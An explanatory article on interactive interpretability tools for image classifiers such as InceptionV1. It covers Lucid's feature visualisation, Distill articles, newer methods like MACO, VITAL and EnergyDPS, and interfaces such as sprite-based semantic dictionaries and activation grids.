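# Interactive Tools for Exploring Vision Networks: Lucid, Distill and Explorable Explanations

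## What a vision network contains and what these tools show of it

Interactive tools for exploring vision networks are web pages and software libraries that let people look inside a neural network that classifies images. Such a network is a program that turns an image into a label through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses millions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts using labelled examples. Nobody writes the rules the network uses to tell a beagle from a Labrador, and reading the weights does not reveal them. Since about 2015, researchers have tried to make the arithmetic visible, mostly by drawing small pictures of what parts of the network respond to and letting readers click through them.

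Researchers use these tools to find out how a particular network arrives at its outputs and to check each other's claims about its parts. They need access to every part, including the ugly and confusing ones. Students of machine learning and other curious people use the tools to learn how networks of this kind work in general, and they are usually better off with a few parts and someone to explain them.

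### One photograph through InceptionV1

Most of the tools show the same network, which is small and old by the standards of 2026. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced it as GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014), and people who study it now mostly call it InceptionV1. They built it for the 2014 round of an image recognition contest that used 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some of the classes are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The network won the contest, and *Optimal Approach for Image Recognition using Deep Convolutional Architecture* (2019) puts its top-5 error at about 6.67%, meaning that for roughly one picture in fifteen the correct class was not among the five that the network ranked highest.

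A photograph of a Labrador retriever enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer is a convolution, in which a small filter, 7 pixels by 7, slides over the photograph two pixels at a time. At each stop the network multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result, called an activation, measures how strongly the filter responds at that position. One filter applied across the whole image produces one channel, and a neuron is one channel at one position. The first layer has 64 filters, so its output is 64 channels on a grid of 112 by 112 positions.

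Later layers process the channels from the layer below much as the first layer processes the colours. At some points in the network, a pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, which halves the width and height of the grid. Most of the network consists of nine "Inception modules". Each module runs filters of several sizes in parallel on the same input and stacks the results. For example, the module that the visualisation tools call mixed4d gets 112 channels from 1×1 filters, 288 from 3×3 filters, 64 from 5×5 filters and 64 from a pooling branch, for a total of 528.

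The sizes that Szegedy and colleagues give for the main stages work out as follows.

| Stage | Positions | Channels | Numbers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 colours | 150,528 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 376,320 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 103,488 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Average over positions | 1 × 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
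| Class scores | none | 1,000 classes | 1,000 |

As the photograph moves through the network, the grid gets coarser and the list of detectors gets longer. Neighbouring positions in mixed4d are 16 pixels apart in the photograph, though each neuron there responds to a wider patch. The detectors also respond to more complicated things. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) roughly outlines the progression: edges or corners in the first layer, then components such as a door or a leaf, and whole buildings or trees in the last few layers.

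After mixed5b the network averages each of the 1,024 channels over its 49 positions, which throws away what remained of location. For each class it then computes a weighted sum of those averages. This raw score is the class's logit. A last step, softmax, turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(1000))]

where z(k) is the logit of class k. If the logit for Labrador is 2 higher than the logit for beagle, then Labrador comes out e², or about 7.4, times as probable as beagle, whatever the other 998 logits are. The probability of Labrador itself does depend on all the others. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe logits as the evidence for each class and probabilities as the likelihood of each class given that evidence. A class can therefore gain probability merely because its rivals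 lost evidence. For someone who wants to know what in the picture counted towards "Labrador", the logit is the better number to trace.

Several different copies of InceptionV1 are in circulation, so a channel number is useful only with the name of the copy it belongs to. OpenAI mentioned five versions when it announced a catalogue of network visualisations, and the copy that OpenVINO documents has 1,001 outputs instead of 1,000.

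### Three ways to cut the block

The 103,488 activations at layer mixed4d form a block 14 positions wide, 14 high and 528 channels deep. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) picture every hidden layer (any layer between input and output) as such a block. An interface has to divide the block in some way before it can draw anything.

Dividing the activations by position gives 196 lists of 528 numbers. Each list contains every detector's response at one place in the photograph, such as around the dog's left ear. Responses to fur, ear, snout and background are all in the same list, so a display that shows only that this place mattered for "Labrador" doesn't show which detector was responsible.

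Cutting by channel gives 528 maps of 14 by 14. Each map shows where one detector fired, and a user can lay it over the photograph as a heatmap. If a designer instead reduces each channel to a single total, the display can show that a floppy-ear detector supported "Labrador retriever" but not that it fired on the ears. Olah and colleagues consider the combination of detector and location much more interesting than either alone.

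Single neurons keep both pieces of information, but there are too many to look at one by one. At one neuron per second, a reader would need almost 29 hours to get through mixed4d for one photograph. Even the layer's 528 channels are a lot to show a reader.

Apart from the problem of size, the numbers have no meaning on their own. The order of the channels is an accident of training, so channel 200 is not "between" channels 199 and 201 in any sense. Activations also have no familiar units that would let a person recognise a value as large or small. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in a blog post also called *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, give the example "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which they say does not help even experts.

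Feature visualisation optimises an image to make a chosen unit (a neuron, a channel, an output class or any other part of the network that a tool can show) fire strongly, so the reader sees a picture instead of the unit's index number. Attribution estimates how much one part of the network contributed to another part or to the output, so the reader can tell whether a detector that fired also mattered. An interface that combines the two can show that a detector for floppy ears fired and that this raised the score for "Labrador retriever".

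Olah and colleagues chose InceptionV1 for their demonstrations because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful to them, though they did not know why. The best-known examples of these techniques therefore come from a network well suited to them, and other networks may not look as tidy.

### Explorable explanations

Many of these tools are explorable explanations, which are articles or pages whose diagrams the reader can operate to test the ideas being explained. *Explorable Explanations* (2011), by the interface designer Bret Victor, popularized the term. One of its examples is a paragraph about a proposed $18 charge on California vehicle registrations to pay for state parks. The reader can drag the $18 up or down, and the rest of the paragraph changes to match, including whether the parks could stay open. Another example is a textbook passage about a digital audio filter. By changing the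 filter's settings, the reader can discover that the passage's formula for the cutoff frequency is only an approximation.

For Victor, the text of an explorable explanation must work as ordinary prose for readers who don't use the interactive parts, and the author must guide those who do. A widget that leaves people to work things out for themselves does not qualify.

An older experiment gives this some support. *Explanatory Visualization in an Educational Programming Environment* (Brusilovsky, 1994), which already used the phrase "explorable explanations" in passing for annotated programming examples, describes teenagers in Moscow debugging their first programs. Assistants offered one kind of help after another until the student understood the mistake. In 64 of 167 cases, an animation of the running program was enough. Adding a worded explanation of each step resolved another 34, and fitting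 that explanation to the student's knowledge resolved 11 more. The worded help always came after the animation, and a person spoke it aloud, so extra time and a human voice may account for part of the gain. Still, many students remained stuck after watching the animation.

In a 2024 postscript, Victor complains that people now apply the term "explorable explanation" to any article with interactive pictures. He had wanted a written argument based on models that the reader can inspect, change and use to rebut the author. He still recommends the journal Distill, but notes that nearly all articles of this sort aim to teach. His distinction resembles the one between learners and researchers. A student uses a diagram to understand an idea that the author already has right, while a researcher who reads that a channel detects cars wants to open the channel and check. The researcher's use is closer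 to Victor's original sense, although most of these tools let the reader inspect the network without changing it.

### From 2015 to 2021

In June 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google repeatedly altered photographs to strengthen whatever a chosen layer of a network already detected in them. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird became a detailed bird. They also generated images of single classes from noise, and one network's dumbbells came with a muscular arm attached. They suggested that the network had perhaps never been trained on a dumbbell without one. Such a flaw is obvious in an image but would not show in an accuracy score. After questions from programmers and artists, they released the code on 1 July in a second post, *DeepDream* (2015). The name stuck, and a small art movement grew up around it. The method was imprecise as a research tool because enhancing a whole layer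 does not show which channel is responsible for what.

In the same month, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) released the Deep Visualization Toolbox, a program for examining single channels, with *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. The program runs a close relative of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, on live webcam video. It draws the fifth convolutional layer as 256 small grey pictures of 13 by 13 positions, one for each channel. Selecting a channel shows an enlarged map, optimised images, and the nine training-image patches that activate it most strongly.

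Channel 151 responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no class for faces. Users could test this themselves by leaning towards the camera or changing the light, which they couldn't do with a printed figure. Channel 2's nine strongest training patches contained dog faces and no flowers, yet in one test image it also fired on the flowers of a patterned blanket. Someone who had seen only those patches would have called it a dog-face detector and been partly wrong. Yosinski and colleagues were surprised to see in the live video that, with no ImageNet object in view, the output probabilities jumped about in response to camera noise, while much of the computation in the lower layers was steadier. These observations come from people trying things out in front of a camera, so they are little evidence of how many channels behave like 151 and how many like 2.

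Yosinski and colleagues had both experts and newcomers in mind. *An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Harley, 2015) describes a viewer built for students. It runs in a browser and shows a network that recognises handwritten digits, drawn in three dimensions with every neuron as a coloured dot. When the user writes a digit on a drawing pad, the layers light up. Someone who slowly turns a 1 into a 2 can watch the "1" output fade while the "2" output brightens. The viewer shows only the connections leading into the neuron under the cursor, because drawing them all at once would produce a solid mass of lines. Clicking the neuron shows its inputs, output and calculation.

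Early users did not know what to do with a "Go" button, so Harley removed it and had the network respond after every stroke. Each response took 36 milliseconds on a desktop computer. He did not measure learning. He wrote that a proper evaluation would be a randomised trial with students, and left that to future work.

Google researchers continued the work behind DeepDream, moving from whole layers to individual neurons. Distill, an online machine learning journal that could publish interactive diagrams, opened in March 2017, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Distill (journal)*. It published *Feature Visualization* that November. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* followed on 6 March 2018, along with Lucid, a free library for making feature visualisations, and notebooks that run in a browser with no setup. InfoQ (2020) reported that in April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a public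 catalogue of ready-made visualisations for eight vision networks. Researchers no longer had to generate each picture themselves, which OpenAI said cut the time to look up a neuron from minutes to seconds. Distill (2021) announced on 2 July 2021 that it would stop for a year, and perhaps permanently.

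## How Lucid makes a picture of what a unit detects

To train a network, a program keeps the images as they are and changes the weights. To make a feature visualisation, it keeps the weights as they are and changes the image. It starts from random noise, runs that through the network and reads off the activation of the chosen unit. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to find out how each weight affects the error, then finds out how each pixel affects the activation. The answer, called the gradient, is a list with one number for each pixel and colour. The program nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the activation and begins again. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the step as

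x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

where x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation and η is a small step size. The method, gradient ascent, climbs to a nearby peak, which need not be the highest one, so different starting noise can lead to different pictures.

*Feature Visualization* argues for optimisation over the simpler method of searching a collection of photographs for the ones that activate the unit most, because optimisation separates what makes a unit fire from what merely appears alongside it. Photographs that activate a fur detector will often contain collars and lawns too, but gradient ascent should not add a lawn unless grass raises the activation. Optimisation can also answer questions that a fixed set of photographs cannot, such as how an image would have to change for a second neuron to fire as well.

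### What to maximise

The quantity to maximise, called the objective, depends on which part of the network the picture is meant to show. In the table, A[i, j, c] is the activation of channel c at row i and column j of a layer. As before, z(k) is the logit of class k and p(k) is its probability.

| Target | Objective |
|---|---|
| Neuron | A[i, j, c] |
| Channel | sum of A[i, j, c] over all positions i, j |
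| Whole layer (DeepDream) | sum of A[i, j, c]² over all positions and channels |
| Class logit | z(k) |
| Class probability | p(k) |

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the channel objective for most of their pictures. Because every position counts towards the total, the pattern tends to repeat across the frame. The layer objective squares each activation A, and the slope of A² is proportional to A, so it favors increasing the activations that are already strongest. This is why DeepDream exaggerates what is already in the image.

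For classes, *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising the logit gives better-looking pictures than maximising the probability. The usual explanation is that gradient ascent can raise a class's probability just by lowering the logits of other classes. Maximising the probability of "Labrador" may therefore mostly remove evidence for classes such as "beagle". Another explanation is that the probability is harder to maximise. When all 1,000 classes are about equally likely, the slope of the probability is roughly a thousandth of the slope of the logit. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes that obstacle, but the article reports that this seemed no better than using raw probabilities. That counts somewhat against the second explanation, though the observation was informal and the article leaves the matter open.

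### Why the plain method produces noise

A program that does only what the previous paragraphs describe fills the image with static. The static consists of fine patterns that change from one pixel to the next and mean nothing to a person, although the unit responds to them strongly. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them. With enough steps, some of what the unit really detects shows through, but the fine patterns dominate.

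Nobody fully understands what causes the patterns, but part of the cause is that some layers skip pixels. InceptionV1's first filter is 7 pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, so some pixels fall under 16 placements of the filter and others under 12 or 9. Neighbouring pixels therefore receive unequal shares of the gradient during backpropagation, which creates a checkerboard. Pooling layers have a similar effect.

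A picture's activation score does not indicate whether the picture is any good. The Lucid tutorial draws channel 476 of layer mixed4a several times and prints the score after 512 steps. The picture made with no protection against noise is unreadable but scores about 2,420, while the one made with strong protection scores about 1,196. The comparison is slightly unfair because the protected picture is scored on a shifted and rotated copy, but the unreadable one clearly does not score lower.

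There are several remedies, each with a drawback. One is to penalise high frequencies, or fine detail. The program maximises f(x) − λR(x), where R(x) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, which are fine detail too. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, reduces this damage a little.

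Another remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. This suppresses checkerboards that depend on exact pixel positions but preserves features such as ears. Even small changes help a lot, especially when combined with some control of high frequencies.

The most powerful remedy is a learned prior, a second network trained on real photographs that turns a short list of numbers into a natural-looking image. The program then searches only among the images this second network can make. The results look the most like photographs, but a viewer can't tell whether a realistic dog's snout came from the network under study or from the second network. *Feature Visualization* places all these methods on a scale from unrestricted optimisation, which avoids misleading correlations but produces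 static, to real photographs, where dogs often appear with collars and lawns that the unit may not detect.

### Optimising waves instead of pixels

Lucid's pictures owe much of their quality to a change in how the program describes the image. Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and the Fourier transform converts pixels into the strengths and positions of those waves. In photographs the broad waves carry most of the energy. Lucid stores the image as a set of wave coefficients z and multiplies them by fixed weights w, large for broad waves and small for fine ones, before converting back to pixels:

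x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. The program runs gradient ascent on z instead of on x. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave with a tenth of another's weight grows a hundredth as fast, because the weight multiplies the gradient for z and then multiplies the change in z again when the program converts z to pixels. Lucid's recipe uses the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each coefficient separately. This roughly cancels one of the two factors, so the wave grows about a tenth as fast.

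Colours need similar treatment. In photographs, red, green and blue mostly rise and fall together, since a brighter spot is usually brighter in all three. Olah and his co-authors measured these correlations in the training images and used them to express the colours as three uncorrelated quantities.

The two changes alter the steepest direction, and so which peak the program reaches and how quickly, but they don't rule out any image or move the peaks. In the tutorial, channel 2 of mixed4a scores about 809 after 512 steps on raw pixels and about 1,191 with waves and uncorrelated colours. This is only one channel, but it fits the article's remark that such pictures develop faster. It is less clear whether the method only saves time. Pixel-based pictures keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that they are just slow. But the waves seem to reduce the static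 even with every other protection switched off.

### The published recipe

For most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, the program took 2,560 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, using waves and uncorrelated colours. At each step it did the following to the image, in this order:

- pad the edges by 16 pixels
- shift it by up to 16 pixels
- scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05
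- rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5
- shift it again by up to 8 pixels
- crop the padding off

The article warns that fair comparisons are hard because each method has its own settings to tune, and it does not claim that these numbers are the best.

### Several pictures of one unit, and one picture of two

A single optimised picture shows one thing that excites a unit, and the unit may respond to others. To find them, Lucid can optimise several pictures at once and reward them for being different. For each picture it computes a table G, with one entry for each pair of channels c and d in a layer:

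G[c, d] = sum over positions i, j of A[i, j, c] · A[i, j, d]

An entry is large when the two channels fire in the same places. The table describes the picture's textures and ignores where in the frame they are, so two pictures of the same thing in different corners count as alike. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of pictures a and b:

C = − sum over a and b ≠ a of (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

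The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two tables have the same proportions. The program maximises C together with the usual objective.

Channel 143 of mixed4a shows why this is useful. Its diverse pictures all contain the texture of fur, which suggests that the channel detects fur. The ordinary picture alone could suggest a detector for the tops of dogs' heads, because it has eyes and downward-curving edges, but some of the diverse pictures have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards. Photographs broadly confirm that the channel responds to fur texture, including one of a spoon that activates it because its texture and colour resemble dog fur. The diverse pictures for channel 55 of mixed4e show cats, foxes and cars. This neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, so a better picture would not reduce it to a single concept.

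The diversity term's pressure to make pictures differ can introduce things unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes. It also divides things up unnaturally, so a channel that responds to balls gets pictures that mix several kinds instead of one of footballs and another of golf balls. Starting by grouping real photographs separates such cases more cleanly.

Optimising one picture for two units shows how they combine. For example, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gives a black and white mosaic. A Lucid notebook combines a channel nicknamed "large fluffy", which scores about 791 when optimised alone, with one nicknamed "art", which scores about 1,147. The joint picture scores 1,273, about two-thirds of the sum, so the two detectors partly competed for the same pixels in that run.

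In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018) make a series of pictures that shift gradually from what one neuron detects to what another detects. If a program optimises each frame separately, objects can appear in different places from frame to frame. Lucid's notebook counters this by building six frames from shared coarse images, plus a separate fine image for each frame.

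### The library and its present state

The Lucid tutorial divides a visualisation into three parts that a user can change independently. The objective says what to visualise, the parameterisation says how to describe the image, and the transforms are the disturbances the picture must survive. A "model zoo" supplies ready-trained networks, and a rendering function runs the optimisation. A minimal program is short:

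```python
import lucid.modelzoo.vision_models as models
import lucid.optvis.render as render

model = models.InceptionV1()
model.load_graphdef()
render.render_vis(model, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476")
```

The two lines in the middle load InceptionV1 with its trained weights. The last line names a layer and a channel, which Lucid turns into a channel objective. "pre_relu" means that the objective uses the value before the network replaces negative totals with zero. After that replacement, a unit with a negative total would have a gradient of zero, so the optimization couldn't increase its activation. The function starts from noise, takes 512 optimization steps, prints the score and shows the picture.

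The call doesn't specify waves, colours or rotations because Lucid supplies them. According to Lucid's style-transfer notebook, the wave-based image with uncorrelated colours proved so useful and stable that it became the default, and a set of transforms is also built in. Users who want control can specify these parts themselves. They can also add objectives with a plus sign, so a picture for two channels takes one more term. This design is convenient for research, but a beginner who runs the short call may not realise how many choices went into the picture.

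Many of the notebooks reproduce figures from Distill articles. A reader could open one in Colab, Google's online notebook service, change a channel number and get a new picture.

That convenience is mostly gone. According to Lucid's description, it does not support version 2 of TensorFlow, the machine-learning library it runs on, and its volunteer maintainers have little time for support. Users could once switch Colab back to version 1 with a single line, but Colab dropped that option, which led to the creation of a Lucid fork (an independent copy of the code). Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the original as archived, with its last change in February 2023.

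Lim Swee Kiat adapted Lucid to PyTorch, the main alternative to TensorFlow, under the name Lucent, and Tom Lieberum developed it further. The call is nearly the same as in Lucid. Lucent's documentation describes the project as under active development, while its package page still lists it as "pre-alpha". The latest release on piwheels' *torch-lucent* page is from May 2021. Someone who made a fork for teaching wrote that Lucent seemed abandoned and no longer worked with Colab's standard libraries. Lucent's original repository did receive a change in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, so the project may be neglected rather than abandoned. Xplique, a newer toolbox that builds on Lucid, includes both the 2017 method and its successor, MACO.

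Researchers still use the technique, although Lucid itself has fallen out of use. *SALVE* (2025) combines gradient ascent, random transforms and a penalty on differences between pixels to picture the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features. Zhu and Cangelosi optimise images described as waves for 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them by attention. Ladybirds and pineapples are recognisable in the pictures from all four networks, but the transformer's pictures are more diffuse and lack clear outlines.

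### MACO: fixing the strength of each wave

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured part of the trouble with newer networks in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They used the 2017 method to make ten pictures for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 classes and averaged the strengths of the waves in them. The pictures had far more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. Pictures made from older networks such as VGG did not have this excess. The weights w slow the growth of the fine waves but don't stop it, and in deep networks these waves eventually appear in the picture.

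MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimisation, removes the possibility. Every wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which says where its crests fall. MACO sets each magnitude to its average over ImageNet and lets gradient ascent change only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))

where r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ the phases. People recognise objects mainly from phase, since that is what lines waves up into edges and shapes. Fixing r also halves the number of values to optimise. MACO needs only two transforms, a little random noise and a random crop, and Fel and colleagues ran it for 256 steps. The program also averages the gradients it computes along the way and makes the parts of the picture that mattered least transparent.

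They compared 500 class pictures from each method. One test measured how often other networks recognised pictures made for a given network. For pictures made from ResNetV2, a convolutional network, the classifier DenseNet identified the right class 93% of the time with MACO and 25% with the 2017 method. Another test used FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images using a classifier's features, with lower scores being better. MACO improved FID much less, from 258 to 242 for one vision transformer and from 318 to 313 for ResNetV2.

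Here too, there is a trade-off between making a picture look natural and making it excite the unit strongly. In one transformer, removing the transparency, crops and noise raised the class's logit from 5.1 to 11.7 but worsened FID from 211 to 325.

Fel and colleagues also showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked them to pick the copy that the network's class unit would respond to more. Some participants had pictures from one of the methods to help them, and a control group had none. Among 174 participants, MACO roughly doubled the odds of a correct choice compared with no pictures, and MACO without the transparency multiplied them by about two and a half. The 2017 pictures did not help significantly. The transformer was harder to understand than the two convolutional networks.

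All the units in this study were output classes, so it did not test whether MACO helps with the inner channels shown in most of Distill's pictures. The task was also sensitive to where the photographs were covered. In a pilot that covered them as an earlier experiment had, people who saw no generated pictures were right 83% of the time, because the cover often hid the object in the copy the unit responded to less and only background in the other. The team then changed where the cover went.

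*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features (2025)* still uses MACO to picture the neurons behind a prediction. However, Fel and colleagues acknowledge that because MACO's fixed magnitudes give each picture a natural mix of waves, the picture may not show something a network relies on if that thing has an unnatural mix.

### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

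MACO's pictures still contain repeated patterns. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for an image that produces the same distribution of activations in each channel as real images of the same thing, instead of one that maximizes activation.

Suppose a channel has four positions, and in real photographs its activations, sorted from low to high, average 0, 0, 0.5 and 4. The picture in progress gives 0.2, 3.0, 0.1 and 2.9, so the detector fires strongly in two places, while in photographs it typically does so in one. VITAL pairs these values with the averages by rank. The largest, 3.0, gets the target 4, the next, 2.9, gets 0.5, and the other two get 0. The program then changes the image to reduce the squared differences from these targets. The second copy of the object fades wherever it is, because the method compares ranks and not positions.

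VITAL uses 50 random training images of a class as the references for that class, and the image patches that most activate an inner unit as the references for that unit. These patches can share irrelevant features, such as the grass behind an animal, so VITAL weights each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the unit. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make a picture of a class, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO. A picture of an inner unit takes two to three minutes.

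These results are for ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text. The last two columns come from a study of 42 people who did a task like the one in the MACO study. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses activation statistics but makes pictures only for classes.

| Method | ResNet50 names the class | CLIP names the class | People correct, class units | People correct, inner units |
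|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 90.48% | 87.30% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 92.86% | 88.89% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 100% | none |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 100% | 95.24% |
| Real photographs | none | 69.1% | none | none |

The CLIP results are the most impressive because CLIP played no part in making the pictures. The differences in the human results are small. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for class units and 126 for inner units. If those were the counts, VITAL beat MACO by three answers on class units and eight on inner units. Görgün and colleagues don't report a control group that saw no pictures, and the 83% in the MACO pilot is a reason to include one.

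The main user study of VITAL had 58 volunteers. They rated from 1 to 5 how well a picture matched a class name, then how well a picture matched real patches that excite an inner unit, and finally described a picture in their own words. VITAL got far more ratings of 4 and 5 than the other methods. A language model then scored how close each description came to the true class name, and VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than the others'. At the fifth percentile, VITAL scored about 0.5, against about 0.25 for the rest. The descriptions are the best evidence because the volunteers had no hint of the answer. The comparison with real patches favours VITAL because it builds its pictures from patches of that kind.

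The paper overstates VITAL's advantage when it describes its FID scores as more than ten times better than those of other methods. In the appendix, where all five networks are measured with the same ResNet50 features, VITAL's scores are between 1.6 and 6 times better than MACO's, and DeepInversion does better than VITAL on ResNet50.

What a person sees in a VITAL picture depends a good deal on which photographs are used as references. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images of other classes to the references, CLIP's recognition fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. ResNet50 still named the intended class 99.9% of the time, so the network's own classification doesn't reveal the problem. By first grouping a polysemantic channel's patches, VITAL can use this dependence to make separate pictures of, for example, a burrito and a dog's body. It still has trouble with complicated scenes such as an ambulance,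 and it loses local detail, which distorted a Persian cat.

### EnergyDPS: sampling from a diffusion model

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to illustrating a unit with the image that maximises its activation. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but it will almost certainly never occur. In the same way, the maximising image can be unlike any image that normally activates the unit. Picking the few photographs that activate it most has a different weakness, because small changes in the cut-off can change which ones appear.

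They want typical images in which the unit is active, and describe them with a probability distribution:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here p(x) is how likely x is as a natural image, s(x) is the activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. When β is zero, the formula gives natural images. As β grows, images that strongly activate the unit become more common, but they still have to be plausible. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to natural images as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one distribution differs from another.

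EnergyDPS draws approximate samples with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the program estimates what the finished image will look like, computes the unit's activation on that estimate and changes the image slightly to raise that activation. The method needs no text prompt, so it can be used on units that have no obvious name.

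Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a recent vision model, using features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They chose 100 features at random and adjusted each method to reach about the same activation. Four people rated sets of four pictures from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a common idea, without knowing which method had made them. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through text prompts. Two AI raters also put EnergyDPS first. EnergyDPS clearly led on one automatic measure of image quality, with 0.58 against 0.42 for MACO, but nearly tied with DiffExplainer on another, with 6.78 against 6.75. The tests did not include VITAL.

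A high rating shows that people saw a common idea in the pictures, but that idea may not be what the feature detects. Matching the activations gives some protection, since every set did excite its feature. But the diffusion model is a learned prior, and the worry with such priors is that they will fill in a plausible animal around whatever small pattern the feature needs. Zhou and colleagues accept that a preference for natural images may hide evidence that the model uses but that looks unnatural. For instance, the pictures for a feature that responds to a compression artefact could look like ordinary photographs in which the artefact is easy to miss. EnergyDPS is also slower than gradient ascent and needs more memory.

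## How sprites turn activations into pictures

A semantic dictionary is an interface that shows the strongest channels at a position in a photograph as small pictures of what they respond to, instead of as numbers. A user who points at a dog's head might see icons that look like a floppy ear, a snout and fur, each with a bar showing how strongly its channel fired. Ian Johnson and Chris Olah coined the name while working on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

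Lucid's version, applied to layer mixed4d, works like this:

1. The program runs InceptionV1 once on the photograph and keeps the layer's activations, which are 528 numbers at each of 14 by 14 positions.
2. At each position it sorts the channels by activation and stores the numbers and activations of the top four.
3. It passes these to a small web page, which shows the photograph under an invisible grid of 14 by 14 squares.
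4. When the pointer enters a square, the page outlines the square in orange and draws the four icons with their bars.

The network runs only in the first step, so the icons can change as the pointer moves. The page opens at the position with the highest single activation in the photograph. An activation of 1,000 gets a bar 110 pixels high, and an activation of 500 gets one 55 pixels high. The scale is the same everywhere, so users can compare positions.

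### The sprite sheet

The icons are feature visualisations, and making them for InceptionV1 takes a few hours on a graphics processor. Lucid's developers did this in advance for eight of the nine Inception modules, mixed3a to mixed5a, and published the results as sprite sheets. A sprite is the icon of one channel, and a sprite sheet is a large image that holds all the icons of a layer in rows. For a layer with 528 channels, the browser downloads one file instead of 528 and shows a different part of it for each icon.

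To do so, the page opens a window of 110 by 110 pixels and slides the sheet behind it. The sheet for mixed4d has 22 icons per row. Channels, rows and columns all count from zero, so channel n is at

column = n mod 22

row = ⌊n / 22⌋

where "mod" gives the remainder after division and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Channel 97 is in column 9 and row 4, because 97 = 4 × 22 + 9. The page therefore moves the sheet 9 × 110 = 990 pixels to the left and 4 × 110 = 440 pixels up.

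The sheet for mixed4e has 28 icons per row. A programmer who kept that number for mixed4d would get column 13 and row 3 for channel 97, and would show the icon for channel 79 instead. This mistake is easy to miss because nothing on the screen would look wrong. The same thing happens if the sheet and the activations come from different copies of InceptionV1.

A channel has the same icon in every photograph because the icons come from a ready-made sheet. If a floppy-ear channel fires on the flap of a leather bag, the user still sees an ear. This can help the user spot a misfiring detector, but the icon is not evidence that the photograph contains an ear.

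*Illuminated Decision Trees with Lucid* (2019) uses the icons without a pointer. For a small network trained on images of blood cells, it draws the strongest channel's icon at each position in a 10 by 10 grid, with larger icons for stronger activations. The display showed that channel 44 responded mostly to the background, not the cell.

### One picture for everything at a position

An activation grid takes all 528 channels into account. For each position, the program makes a new picture that excites the channels in roughly the same mixture as that part of the photograph did. It maximises

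score(x) = sum over channels c of v[c] · A[c](x)

where v[c] is the activation of channel c at that position in the photograph and A[c](x) is its activation in the new picture x. If one channel fired at 400 and another at 40, raising the first by a given amount adds ten times as much to the score as raising the second. Weak channels still count, and many of them together can change the picture.

The program then arranges the 196 pictures by position into a mosaic in which a reader can still make out the layout of the photograph. Neighbouring cells come from overlapping patches of the photograph, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* notes, so one ear can appear in several cells.

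*Activation Grids*, the Lucid notebook for this technique, starts with a simple version that optimises every picture independently. Some dog snouts may then face left and others right, which is distracting, and the program can run out of memory on lower layers, which have more positions. To save memory, the improved version optimises a random batch of 64 pictures at each step. The demonstration runs for 1,024 steps, so it updates each of the 196 pictures about 334 times on average.

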